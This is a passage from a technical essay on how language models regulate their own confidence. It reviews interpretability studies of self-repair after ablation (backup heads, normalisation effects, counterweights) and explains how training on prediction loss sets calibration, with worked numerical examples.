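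Changing the text gives some idea of what the late layers respond to. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models whether news articles from three collections were real or fake. In all nine combinations of model and collection, confidence overshot and then fell in the last layers, as it had in Phi-2. On one collection, LLaMA-3-8B ended with an accuracy of 87% and a calibration error of only 0.016.

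They then used articles that another language model had rewritten, with fake news in the style of reputable newspapers and real news in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, but confidence stayed high, so the calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On the most damaging version, all nine combinations did worse than random guessing. In a separate comparison, neutral rewrites changed the calibration error by at most 0.10, while sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40.

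The late layers don't keep confidence close to actual accuracy on every kind of text. They may reduce confidence by a fixed amount, or in response to cues that become unreliable when the style changes. They may also regulate confidence towards an internal estimate that is wrong because of the style, like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. Singh and colleagues add that the sensational rewrites may simply be unfamiliar text, on which the models would do badly at any task.

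*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* provides some evidence that models do not respond to their own uncertainty. It applied a variant of the logit lens to five models and 12 datasets, and found that the probability of the final answer changed across layers in much the same way whether the output was certain or uncertain. If later layers responded strongly to the model's confidence, one would expect these changes to differ, although this kind of comparison could miss a small correction.

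The late layers as a group could still provide feedback across the network's depth. Testing this would require artificially raising confidence at around layer 25, keeping the text the same, and checking whether the remaining layers reduce it by more than usual. Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues report such an experiment.

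## What compensates when a component is removed

Researchers have more often removed a component from a language model than changed the model's confidence directly. After a removal, later components tend to make up for part of the loss. This self-repair has several known causes, and any of them could in principle be a regulator, a backup or a side effect of fixed arithmetic.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

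Kevin Wang and colleagues found self-repair while working out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2023). Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others took over the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). The logit of "Mary" is normally 2.57 above that of "John", and removing all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects would predict.

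McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. Removing attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to that logit. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

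Some late MLP layers responded too. In the intact model they had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If feedback were the cause, its gain would be about 2.3.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why such a figure doesn't reveal the cause. One component outputs x, which normally equals some input u, and a second component adds f to it, so the result is y = x + f. Two very different choices of f make y immune to the removal of x:

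- Erasure: f = −x. The second component always cancels the first, so y is zero before and after the removal.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise. The second component is silent until the first fails, then replaces it.

In the real model, the balance between these two depended on the depth of the removed layer. When an early layer was removed, most of the response came from later attention layers. When layer 23 (of 32) was removed, almost all of it came from MLP layers that had been erasing.

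It is unclear why training would produce backup components when none are removed in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout encourages this duplication, but DeepMind had trained this Chinchilla model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training steps may occasionally break a component by accident, which would have an effect similar to dropout.

If the backup heads regulated confidence, they should respond to any earlier damage that changes the output by the same amount. Gong and colleagues tested something close to this. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much harm removing them did, and in how far removing them shifted the output distribution. They then ranked all the other heads by how much more each one mattered after a set was removed. A known backup head ranked above an ordinary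 head 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time when the matched sets were removed, which is no better than guessing.

The backup heads therefore respond to the failure of one particular part, like the spare heater. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. The test with matched sets only looked for the eight known backups, so other heads might still respond to general damage.

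### Repair by the final normalisation

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models while the models read ordinary text. A good part of the repair came from the final normalisation, though they had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of it. Entropy neurons also use the division in this normalisation.

Let S be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream **r**, and let **u** be the unembedding row of the correct next token. Leaving aside LayerNorm's constant, the token's logit is **r** · **u** / S. Removing a head in the last layer changes the stream by some vector **d** and the divisor to S′, so the new logit is

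logit′ = (**r** · **u** + **d** · **u**) / S′ = (S/S′) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Here ΔDE = **d** · **u** / S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original divisor. Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is then +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The remaining 0.19 is repaired without any mechanism that detects the loss. The small change in the divisor has this effect because it rescales the whole logit, which is much larger than any one head's contribution.

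Removing a head usually shrinks the divisor, because the head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and the stream is shorter without it. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in this model, so only the normalisation comes after the last heads. Zero ablation of one last-layer head still sometimes raised the logit that the head had been promoting.

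This repairs logits but doesn't hold confidence steady. The table uses the earlier example, in which "cup", "glass" and "bowl" have logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the entropy is 0.44 nats. In each row, removing a head lowers a single logit by 1 and shortens the residual stream enough to multiply all the logits by 1.1.

| Head removed | Logits before rescaling | Entropy | Logits after rescaling | Entropy |
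|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that promotes "cup" | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 3.3, 2.2, 0 | 0.67 |
| One that promotes "glass" | 4, 1, 0 | 0.27 | 4.4, 1.1, 0 | 0.22 |

The rescaling lowers the entropy in both rows, which moves it closer to 0.44 in the first row and further from it in the second. A regulator would have to raise the entropy in the second row.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They warn against taking the number literally. The share varies so much between tokens that they set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100% before averaging. For example, shares of −300%, 20% and 500% would average 40% with these limits and 73% without them.

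The 30% estimate may also include some work by entropy neurons. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the repair to the normalisation. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect, so if removing a head made one less active and the stream got shorter as a result, the repair would be attributed to the normalisation. Some of the repair is certainly passive, because it still occurred when the experimenters froze every later component and let only the divisor change.

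Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head, it varied greatly from token to token, and for some heads it had no clear relation to the size of the contribution lost. Sometimes it exceeded that contribution, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. A well-adjusted regulator would not overshoot like this, though one that controlled confidence would not necessarily hold any single logit steady.

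### Components that stop opposing

Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The neuron adds nothing to replace the head's contribution, though the small drop makes it look as if it does.

In several models, some neurons in the last MLP layer compensate when an attention head is removed. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most, out of the layer's 11,008, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated most had usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out.

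Different neurons helped on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied. This suggests that each neuron suppresses particular tokens, whereas a general confidence mechanism should involve the same few neurons every time. However, the ranking could not have revealed entropy neurons, because it used direct effects.

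Researchers know fairly well what one attention head responds to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for that word, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. This behaviour accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. It also raises the entropy of the model's predictions and reduces overconfidence.

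The head's weights show that its attention depends directly on the token the model is predicting. McDougall and colleagues gave the head each vocabulary token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared how strongly it would attend to every possible earlier token. For 96% of the vocabulary, it attended most to an earlier occurrence of the predicted token.

This head is closer to a sensor than anything found among the entropy neurons, because it responds to what the model is about to predict and suppresses it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers, this head and a similar one in the next layer suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. But the head responds only to predictions of words already in the text, so it affects confidence that comes from copying and would not correct a model that was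 overconfident about a new word.

### Side effect or unfinished work?

Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally. The normalisation result made them more cautious, because it followed from how their own ablations changed the norm of the residual stream. They now think other cases may also be side effects of putting a network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

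Another possible explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the remaining error in the model's answer. Several heads can make the same correction, and the first to make it also adds a signal to the stream that the correction is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the correction instead.

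This would be a kind of feedback across the network's depth, like the square-root program written out as twelve lines. Rushing and Nanda tested this by adding a head's output to the same head's input. Some heads then contributed less, and for one head in GPT-2 Medium, the reduction grew with the amount added. Other heads contributed more, which is the opposite of what regulation requires. When the experimenters gave the backup name movers of GPT-2 Small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names too, so the same signal seems to activate both groups.

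Some evidence suggests that the hypothesis doesn't hold in general. Induction heads don't seem to have replacements, and some tasks need several different heads to act in a fixed order. Even where the hypothesis holds, the error is that a task, such as copying a name, is unfinished. A later head could complete that task without any component measuring how confident the prediction had become.

### Measuring the response at many doses

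Removing a component gives only two measurements, one with it and one without. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why self-repair looks like an emergency response. They gradually varied the strength of one component's signal and found that the other components responded to it throughout.

The models judged statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The verdict margin was the average logit of words like "true" minus that of words like "false", with the sign reversed for false statements so that a positive margin always favoured the right answer. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the margin.

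They expressed any change to a core neuron as a dose. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner, and Δ the partner's activation minus the statement's own. Setting the activation to v then gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For example, if a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, m is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the activation at 5 gives a dose of 1, setting it to 3 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1, which fully reverses the signal. Zero ablation gives −1.5, which makes the neuron indicate "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement, rather than removing its signal.

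At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the margin. They did this by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement and recording how much of the margin disappeared. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

E = own + γλ

where "own" is the contribution when the core gives no signal either way, and γ is the slope. One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B had an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model, it lowered the margin by 0.79. With the core's signal removed, it lowered the margin by 0.39, and with the signal reversed, it had almost no effect. An experimenter who compared only the first two conditions would credit the neuron with repairing 0.40 logits, although it opposed the right answer in both.

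Components with a negative slope, called counterweights, oppose the core's signal and oppose it less as it weakens. Those with a positive slope, called relays, pass the signal on. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood.

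They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the two half doses in between, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The size of a slope was also partly predictable from the weights alone. Components whose input weights pointed along the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but the weights did not predict the slope's sign.

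The normalisation played almost no part in this task. It explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examined closely. It couldn't have explained the whole pattern, because it multiplies each contribution by a positive factor, which can't change the sign, and many counterweights went from opposing the verdict to supporting it at stronger doses. This result is compatible with the 30% estimate because the experiments made different replacements. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with unrelated output, which usually shortens the stream, while this experiment swapped in the opposite signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten it.

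In the name-copying task, seven of the ten heads that could respond to the name movers showed the same kind of linear relationship, and all seven opposed the name movers. The copy suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of opposition that existed before any component was removed.

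### A thermostat would also give a straight line

The straight line is good evidence against a backup that switches on only when another component fails. Such a backup would stay at its resting level until the dose passed some threshold.

We would expect a proportional regulator to have a fixed slope in the intact model too, so finding one is not evidence against a regulator. A graph of a proportional thermostat's heat against the room's temperature is a straight line that slopes downwards, like a counterweight's. The thermostat is also at work whenever the weather is cold, before an experimenter disturbs anything.

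To decide between the two, we need to know what the counterweight reads. If it reads only the core's output, it cancels a fixed share of whatever the core writes and would not respond to a change in the verdict from elsewhere. If it reads the current verdict in the residual stream, it would oppose a change from any source.

The link between slopes and weights shows that counterweights read the direction in which the core writes. This does not by itself favour the first possibility, because the core supplies about half of the margin, so a neuron that read the overall verdict would also have to read that direction.

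Two other experiments by Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights respond to more than one source. In the first, they trained small changes to many layers' outputs that together pushed the verdict towards the wrong answer. Many of the same components responded. Of 31 components that had opposed the verdict or done nothing, 15 switched to supporting it on both true and false statements, whether they swapped the core's signal, applied the trained changes or did both. In the second, which used models with two core neurons, changing both neurons moved the counterweights more than changing either one. At low doses, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

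Counterweights could be weak regulators of the verdict. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, they restored only 6 to 11% of the margin that the experimenters had destroyed, which would correspond to a gain of about 0.1. In the base models they restored 11 to 27%, so instruction tuning did not create this response.

The reference is harder to identify. A counterweight pulls the verdict towards the point where its own contribution is zero. For the four counterweights the paper features, one in each model, that point lies at doses between about −0.4 and −1.3, where the core already favours the wrong answer. Each acts like an air conditioner set to 5 °C in a room at 20 °C. It cools less as the room gets colder, which steadies the temperature a little, but it doesn't hold the room at 5 °C.

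A direct test would leave the core alone and change the verdict by adding a vector orthogonal to the core's output. A counterweight that reads only the core would not respond. If the counterweight did respond, in proportion to the change in the margin, the case for calling it a regulator would be much stronger.

Ahmad and colleagues limit their law to one task at one position in the text, plus the name-copying test. Slightly curved lines fit the data better than straight ones, and the response levels off at doses beyond full reversal. They also accept that a component elsewhere might really be dormant until damage occurs.

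The backup heads that Gong and colleagues call dormant might be an example, but a component that responds linearly can also appear dormant. A component with an own value of 0.10 and a slope of −0.10 contributes nothing in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and contributes 0.10 once the signal is gone. It would look like a spare that had switched on. Distinguishing a switch from a linear response requires intermediate doses, and Gong and colleagues either removed the heads completely or left them alone.

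### Small disturbances that fade

Networks also resist disturbances that don't remove anything. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned the residual stream towards another direction in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, then measured how far it had moved from its original value by the second-to-last layer. Small turns had almost no effect there, but larger ones had a big effect. Researchers call the range of disturbances that have little effect an activation plateau.

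One explanation is error correction. Networks probably represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and each active feature leaks a little into others. The network has to suppress these leaks while still responding to real signals. It should therefore react more to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally strong push split between two features' directions.

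Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this with 33 directions for concepts such as gender, natural languages and programming languages. They found each direction by comparing sentences that differed in the concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For pairs of directions, they fitted the edge of the plateau with

a^p + b^p = 1

where a and b are the two parts of the push, each measured in units of the push that would leave the plateau by itself. If p is 2, the network doesn't treat the two directions as special, and an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same strength as either direction alone. They found a median p of 2.30 for the concept directions and about 2.0 for random ones. At 2.30, an even mixture has to be about 5% stronger to leave the plateau. That is a small difference, but it appeared in all six models they tested.

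This kind of error correction doesn't require measuring the error. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also studied a small network that removes noise using the function tanh³(x), which turns an input of 1 into 0.44 and an input of 0.1 into 0.001. Noise that was a tenth as large as the signal therefore becomes about 0.2% as large. This is passive buffering, because the reduction comes entirely from the function's fixed shape. They add that plateaus in real models may have other causes, such as a general robustness acquired in training.

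The experiment provides little evidence about confidence. Turning the stream keeps its length constant, whereas entropy neurons work by changing that length. The main measurement also stops before the last layer, where these neurons are. p stayed above 2 in additional checks that added vectors without keeping the length constant, or compared the final token probabilities. But p only measures the network's relative sensitivity to different directions. It doesn't show whether a disturbed prediction was more or less confident than the original, or whether anything corrected it.

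### Does entropy recover?

Most of these experiments tracked the logit of one token or a margin between groups of tokens, and either can recover while confidence does not. If the logits of "cup", "glass" and "bowl" go from 4, 2 and 0 to 4, 3 and 0, the logit of "cup" hasn't changed, but the entropy has risen from 0.44 to 0.64 nats. The logit of "true" can also be 2 higher than that of "false" whether the two words together have 99% of the probability or 5%.

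The best available evidence on entropy comes from experiments by Stolfo and colleagues and by Kuleshova and colleagues, in which disabling induction heads made entropy neurons less active. On text where copying matters, losing the induction heads makes the model less confident, and the entropy neurons partly offset this by adding less entropy.

Nobody has reported how much of the change in entropy the entropy neurons offset when induction heads are removed. Measuring this would require removing the heads twice, once with the entropy neurons free to change and once with their activations held at their values in the intact model. Suppose the intact model has an entropy of 1.0 nats, which rises to 1.6 with the neurons held and 1.4 with them free. The neurons would have removed 0.2 of the 0.6 nat deviation, or a third. Dividing that correction by the remaining 0.4 nats gives a gain of 0.5.

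Even that result wouldn't show whether the entropy neurons respond to confidence or to copying. To tell, the experimenter would also have to remove heads that are unrelated to copying but whose removal raises the entropy by the same 0.6 nats when the neurons are held fixed. When the neurons are free to change, the entropy should again fall to about 1.4 nats if they respond to confidence, but stay at 1.6 if they respond only to copying.

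## How training on prediction loss sets calibration

A language model could be well calibrated even if nothing in it corrects its confidence during a prediction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −ln p (the log loss), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model is generally too confident or not confident enough, changing the scale of its logits is enough to lower this loss.

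### The logit scale with the lowest loss

Suppose a network multiplies all its logits *z* by a factor β. If token *y* comes next, the loss is

L = −β z_y + ln Σ exp(β z_j)

The slope of the loss with respect to β is

dL/dβ = Σ p_j z_j − z_y

where the p_j are the probabilities after scaling. The first term is the model's average logit, weighted by its own probabilities. The second is the logit of the token that came next. Over many predictions, the mean slope is zero when the model's average logit equals the average logit of the tokens that occur. This is the lowest point, because the slope increases with β at a rate equal to the variance of the logits, which is never negative.

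The entropy of the same prediction is H = −β Σ p_j z_j + ln Σ exp(β z_j). Subtracting it from the loss gives

L − H = β × dL/dβ

At the best value of β, mean entropy therefore equals mean log loss. If the loss is higher than the entropy, a smaller β would reduce the loss, and if it is lower, a larger β would.

For example, suppose a model always gives two options logits of 2 and 0, and the first is correct 70% of the time. The correct option's logit then averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4.

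| β | Probability of the first option | Model's average logit | Mean entropy (nats) | Mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Without scaling, the model is overconfident and its loss is about twice its entropy. At β = 0.42, its loss equals its entropy, and it gives the first option a probability of 0.70, which matches how often that option is correct.

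### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, tested whether language models' entropy equals their log loss. Cao and colleagues call this equality entropy calibration and show how it relates to ordinary calibration. Replacing confidence with entropy and accuracy with log loss in ordinary calibration gives the condition that predictions with an entropy of 0.6 nats should have an average loss of 0.6 nats. Entropy calibration only requires average entropy to match average loss over all predictions together.

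Their definition uses the model's entropy on text it generates and its loss on human text. The derivation above uses human text for both. So does training, in which the model predicts one token at a time after a real passage. Training therefore gives no guarantee about long generations, where entropy tends to drift upwards.

Braverman and colleagues prove that the equality also holds for generated text if one raises the probability of each whole sequence to the best power and rescales the results to add up to one. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible sequence, and with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

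### What the argument assumes

The network must be able to rescale its logits. Multiplying the gains of the final normalisation by β does this (in LayerNorm, the learned constants must also be multiplied by β). Entropy neurons can vary the scale from one text to another.

Training also has to reach the lowest loss along this one direction, although the rest of the network can be far from its best. It may stop slightly short. For instance, weight decay can shrink the logit scale until the slope of the loss balances its pull, which leaves the model a little underconfident.

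Small calibration errors also add very little to the loss. Braverman and colleagues prove that correcting a gap between entropy and loss lowers the loss by at least the square of the gap divided by twice the largest variance. In the example, the gap is 0.36 and the variance can't exceed 1, so the loss must fall by at least 0.065 nats. It actually falls by 0.12. If the gap were a hundred times smaller, the guaranteed reduction would be ten thousand times smaller.

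Finally, the text on which we measure calibration has to resemble the training data. Suppose an image classifier gets every training image right, giving the correct option a logit of 2 and the other option a logit of 0. The average logit weighted by the model's probabilities is always below 2, so raising β always lowers the training loss. If the classifier is right on only 70% of new images, it becomes more and more overconfident about them as training raises β.

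*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference between training and test loss to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Developers trained those networks to fit small datasets perfectly. Large language models often see each training text only once, so lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often continue past that point.

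### Local loss optimality

A model's mean entropy can equal its mean loss even when the model is miscalibrated, as an example from Błasiok and colleagues shows. Half of the cases have outcome 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other half have outcome 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The two outcomes are therefore equally likely when x is between −1 and 1, and x determines the outcome outside that range. Logistic regression estimates the probability of outcome 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve, which can't follow the sudden jumps in probability at −1 and 1. At x = 0.9, the best curve gives about 0.79, although the true probability is 0.5. Its mean entropy still equals its mean loss because logistic regression can rescale its logits.

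A predictor is perfectly calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when no adjustment of those probabilities would lower its loss, including adjustments that differ from one confidence level to another. For example, if a model's predictions with confidence 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers their average loss from 0.545 to 0.500 nats.

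They also prove a version for predictors that are only nearly optimal. This version uses squared error as the loss and allows only adjustments that change gradually with confidence. The square of the calibration error, measured in a corresponding way, is at most the amount by which the best such adjustment would lower the loss. For example, if no such adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

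A deep network can compute many more adjustments than logistic regression can, for example by devoting a few layers to them. Błasiok and colleagues think a well-trained network would already have made any simple adjustment that lowers its loss. This is plausible, but they present it as a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a coarser kind of miscalibration is small after training on prediction loss. They group all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare the group's total probability under the model with its actual frequency. If the model gives the group a probability of 0.6 but texts from it occur only half the time, slightly reducing the probability of every text in the group lowers the loss. Their analysis doesn't depend on the architecture, so it doesn't assume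 that the model has components such as entropy neurons.

Applying the same adjustment to all text also can't correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of text and well calibrated on another. Nakkiran and colleagues show that for the model to be calibrated on both, there must be no adjustment to its outputs on just one kind that would lower its loss. They expect models to meet this condition when they can easily tell the two kinds apart. Features of the text can then select the right logit scale, so no component has to measure an error during a prediction.

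### Calibration of meanings

The same reasoning may also explain why some models are calibrated about the meaning of whole answers, which is more surprising. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning. They take the total for the most likely meaning as the model's confidence, and call the model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often that meaning is correct.

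Suppose a model's semantic confidence is 0.7 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every answer with the most likely meaning by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. This would lower the confidence to 0.6 and reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per answer. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given set lowers its loss. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for adjustments of this kind.

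A language model can only make such an adjustment one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, before the rest of the answer has been generated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this takes little extra computation if the network can already predict, at each point in the answer, how likely the finished answer is to have the top meaning.

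The remaining step assumes that a base model, one trained only to predict text, is close to locally loss-optimal, so that no adjustment it could easily learn would lower its loss much. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a related result for recurrent networks, an older architecture. If a small test could tell a model's output from real text, building the test into a slightly larger network would lower the loss. So if training minimises the loss at increasing network sizes until a larger network brings little improvement, no small test can tell the output from real text, even though training never has to use such a test.

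The theorem doesn't prove that language models are calibrated. A test of calibration has to compute the model's own confidence, which may take a larger network than the theorem allows for the test. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss at each network size.

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions from their theory and tested them in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each mathematics or general-knowledge question and grouped the answers by meaning, sometimes with the help of another language model.

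The first prediction was that base models would be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were also well calibrated, and calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy.

The second prediction was that further training on something other than prediction loss could break this calibration, and it often did.

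The third was that reasoning step by step could also disrupt calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models were well calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at each problem reach the same answer, the confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer may be right on nearly every problem.

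To test this explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where an add-on succeeded, the original model was usually well calibrated. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one dataset. Most of the add-ons' failures involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. However, the smallest model also had a high calibration error when answering in sentences, and its add-on predicted those answers poorly.

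These results suggest that base models have information about their own likely answers. They do not suggest that any component uses this information to correct confidence during a prediction. Training could have used it to set the weights so that confidence needs no correction on ordinary text.

### Gradient descent as the regulator

During training, there is a feedback loop that regulates calibration. The tokens that actually come next provide the measurement, and the gradient of the loss gives the error and its direction. The weights are the actuator. For the single factor β, a training step of size λ is

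β ← β − λ(Σ p_j z_j − z_y)

In the two-option example, with β at 1 and a step size of 0.1, β rises by 0.024 when the first option is correct and falls by 0.176 when the second is. If the first is correct 70% of the time, β falls by 0.036 per step on average. If it is correct 95% of the time, β rises by 0.014. A single token may therefore push β the wrong way, but the errors average out over many tokens. In a real network, the gradient spreads the correction over all the weights that affect the logit scale.

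The weights accumulate these corrections, as the temperature does in soft actor-critic, but no one sets a target for the entropy. The entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.61 nats in the first case and falls to 0.20 in the second, because training moves the model's probabilities toward how often each option is correct. Training can regulate calibration directly because it has a very large number of known outcomes, which the network lacks during a prediction.

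The loop also responds to damage inside the network. If an experimenter removed a neuron halfway through training and this made the model overconfident, further training would adjust the remaining weights until the slope returned to about zero. After training, the weights are fixed, so the same damage would leave the model overconfident however much text it processed, unless the network could correct the error without changing its weights.

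### Could training build a regulator into the network?

Such a regulator could lower the loss on ordinary text, so training might produce one. Earlier layers will overestimate the right confidence on some texts and underestimate it on others. If a later layer has a second estimate with different errors, combining the two is better than using either alone.

Suppose the earlier layers give a difference between two logits, *c*, with a typical error of 1, and the second estimate, *q*, has an independent error of 0.5. The most accurate weighted average gives *q* four times as much weight as *c*:

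(c + 4q)/5 = q + 0.2(c − q)

This has a typical error of 0.45 and the form of a regulator that removes 80% of the deviation from *q*. If an experimenter raised *c* without changing *q*, the network would remove 80% of that change too, although nobody had trained it to resist such interventions.

The argument only works if the network has two estimates whose errors are at least partly independent. If both come from the same features of the text, they will tend to be wrong together, and comparing them will help little. The network might also improve the earlier estimate instead of correcting it later. The loss depends only on the final probabilities, so a network that corrects its confidence gets the same loss as one that reaches the same probabilities without a correction.

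Late layers that always shrink the logits by the same factor would also reduce a disturbance. With a factor of 0.42, an artificial increase of 1 in a logit difference shrinks to 0.42. This is passive buffering, and it would occur even when the increase made the prediction more accurate.

### Resistance to damage that never occurred in training

Training is even less likely to make confidence resist ablation. Suppose the model with logits of 2 and 0 is calibrated, so the first option is correct 88% of the time, and removing a component doubles the logits. The loss rises from 0.37 to 0.49 nats. If this damage happened at 10% of training steps, a mechanism that prevented the increase would lower the loss by about 0.013 nats per prediction on average. Without such damage during training, the mechanism would not lower the loss, and any weights it needs might be more useful elsewhere.

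Dropout damages the network during training, so it could favour components that compensate for one another. But zeroing random activations is quite different from removing a whole attention head, and any resulting redundancy would protect confidence even if no component measured it. The hydra effect also appeared in models trained without dropout.

Ordinary text can also produce states that resemble an ablation. When nothing in the text repeats, an induction head has little to copy, so later layers have been trained to predict without its contribution. They have not been trained to handle a neuron set to a value that never occurs on real text. If resistance to damage is a by-product of handling varied text, confidence should recover better from ablations that resemble ordinary states than from those that don't, even when both initially change the entropy by the same amount.

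## What happens when calibration itself is disturbed

If a model's confidence has a set point, it should return to that point after something disturbs the model's calibration. Researchers have disturbed calibration by removing LayerNorm, training models on human preferences, letting them write long texts and training them for reward.

Confidence could return after a disturbance in two ways. A regulator inside the network could correct it within a single forward pass, with the weights fixed, or gradient descent could restore it over many training steps by changing the weights. Most of these disturbances change the weights, so they are poor tests for such a regulator, because training that makes a model overconfident may also have altered the regulator's sensor or reference.

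### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed scale

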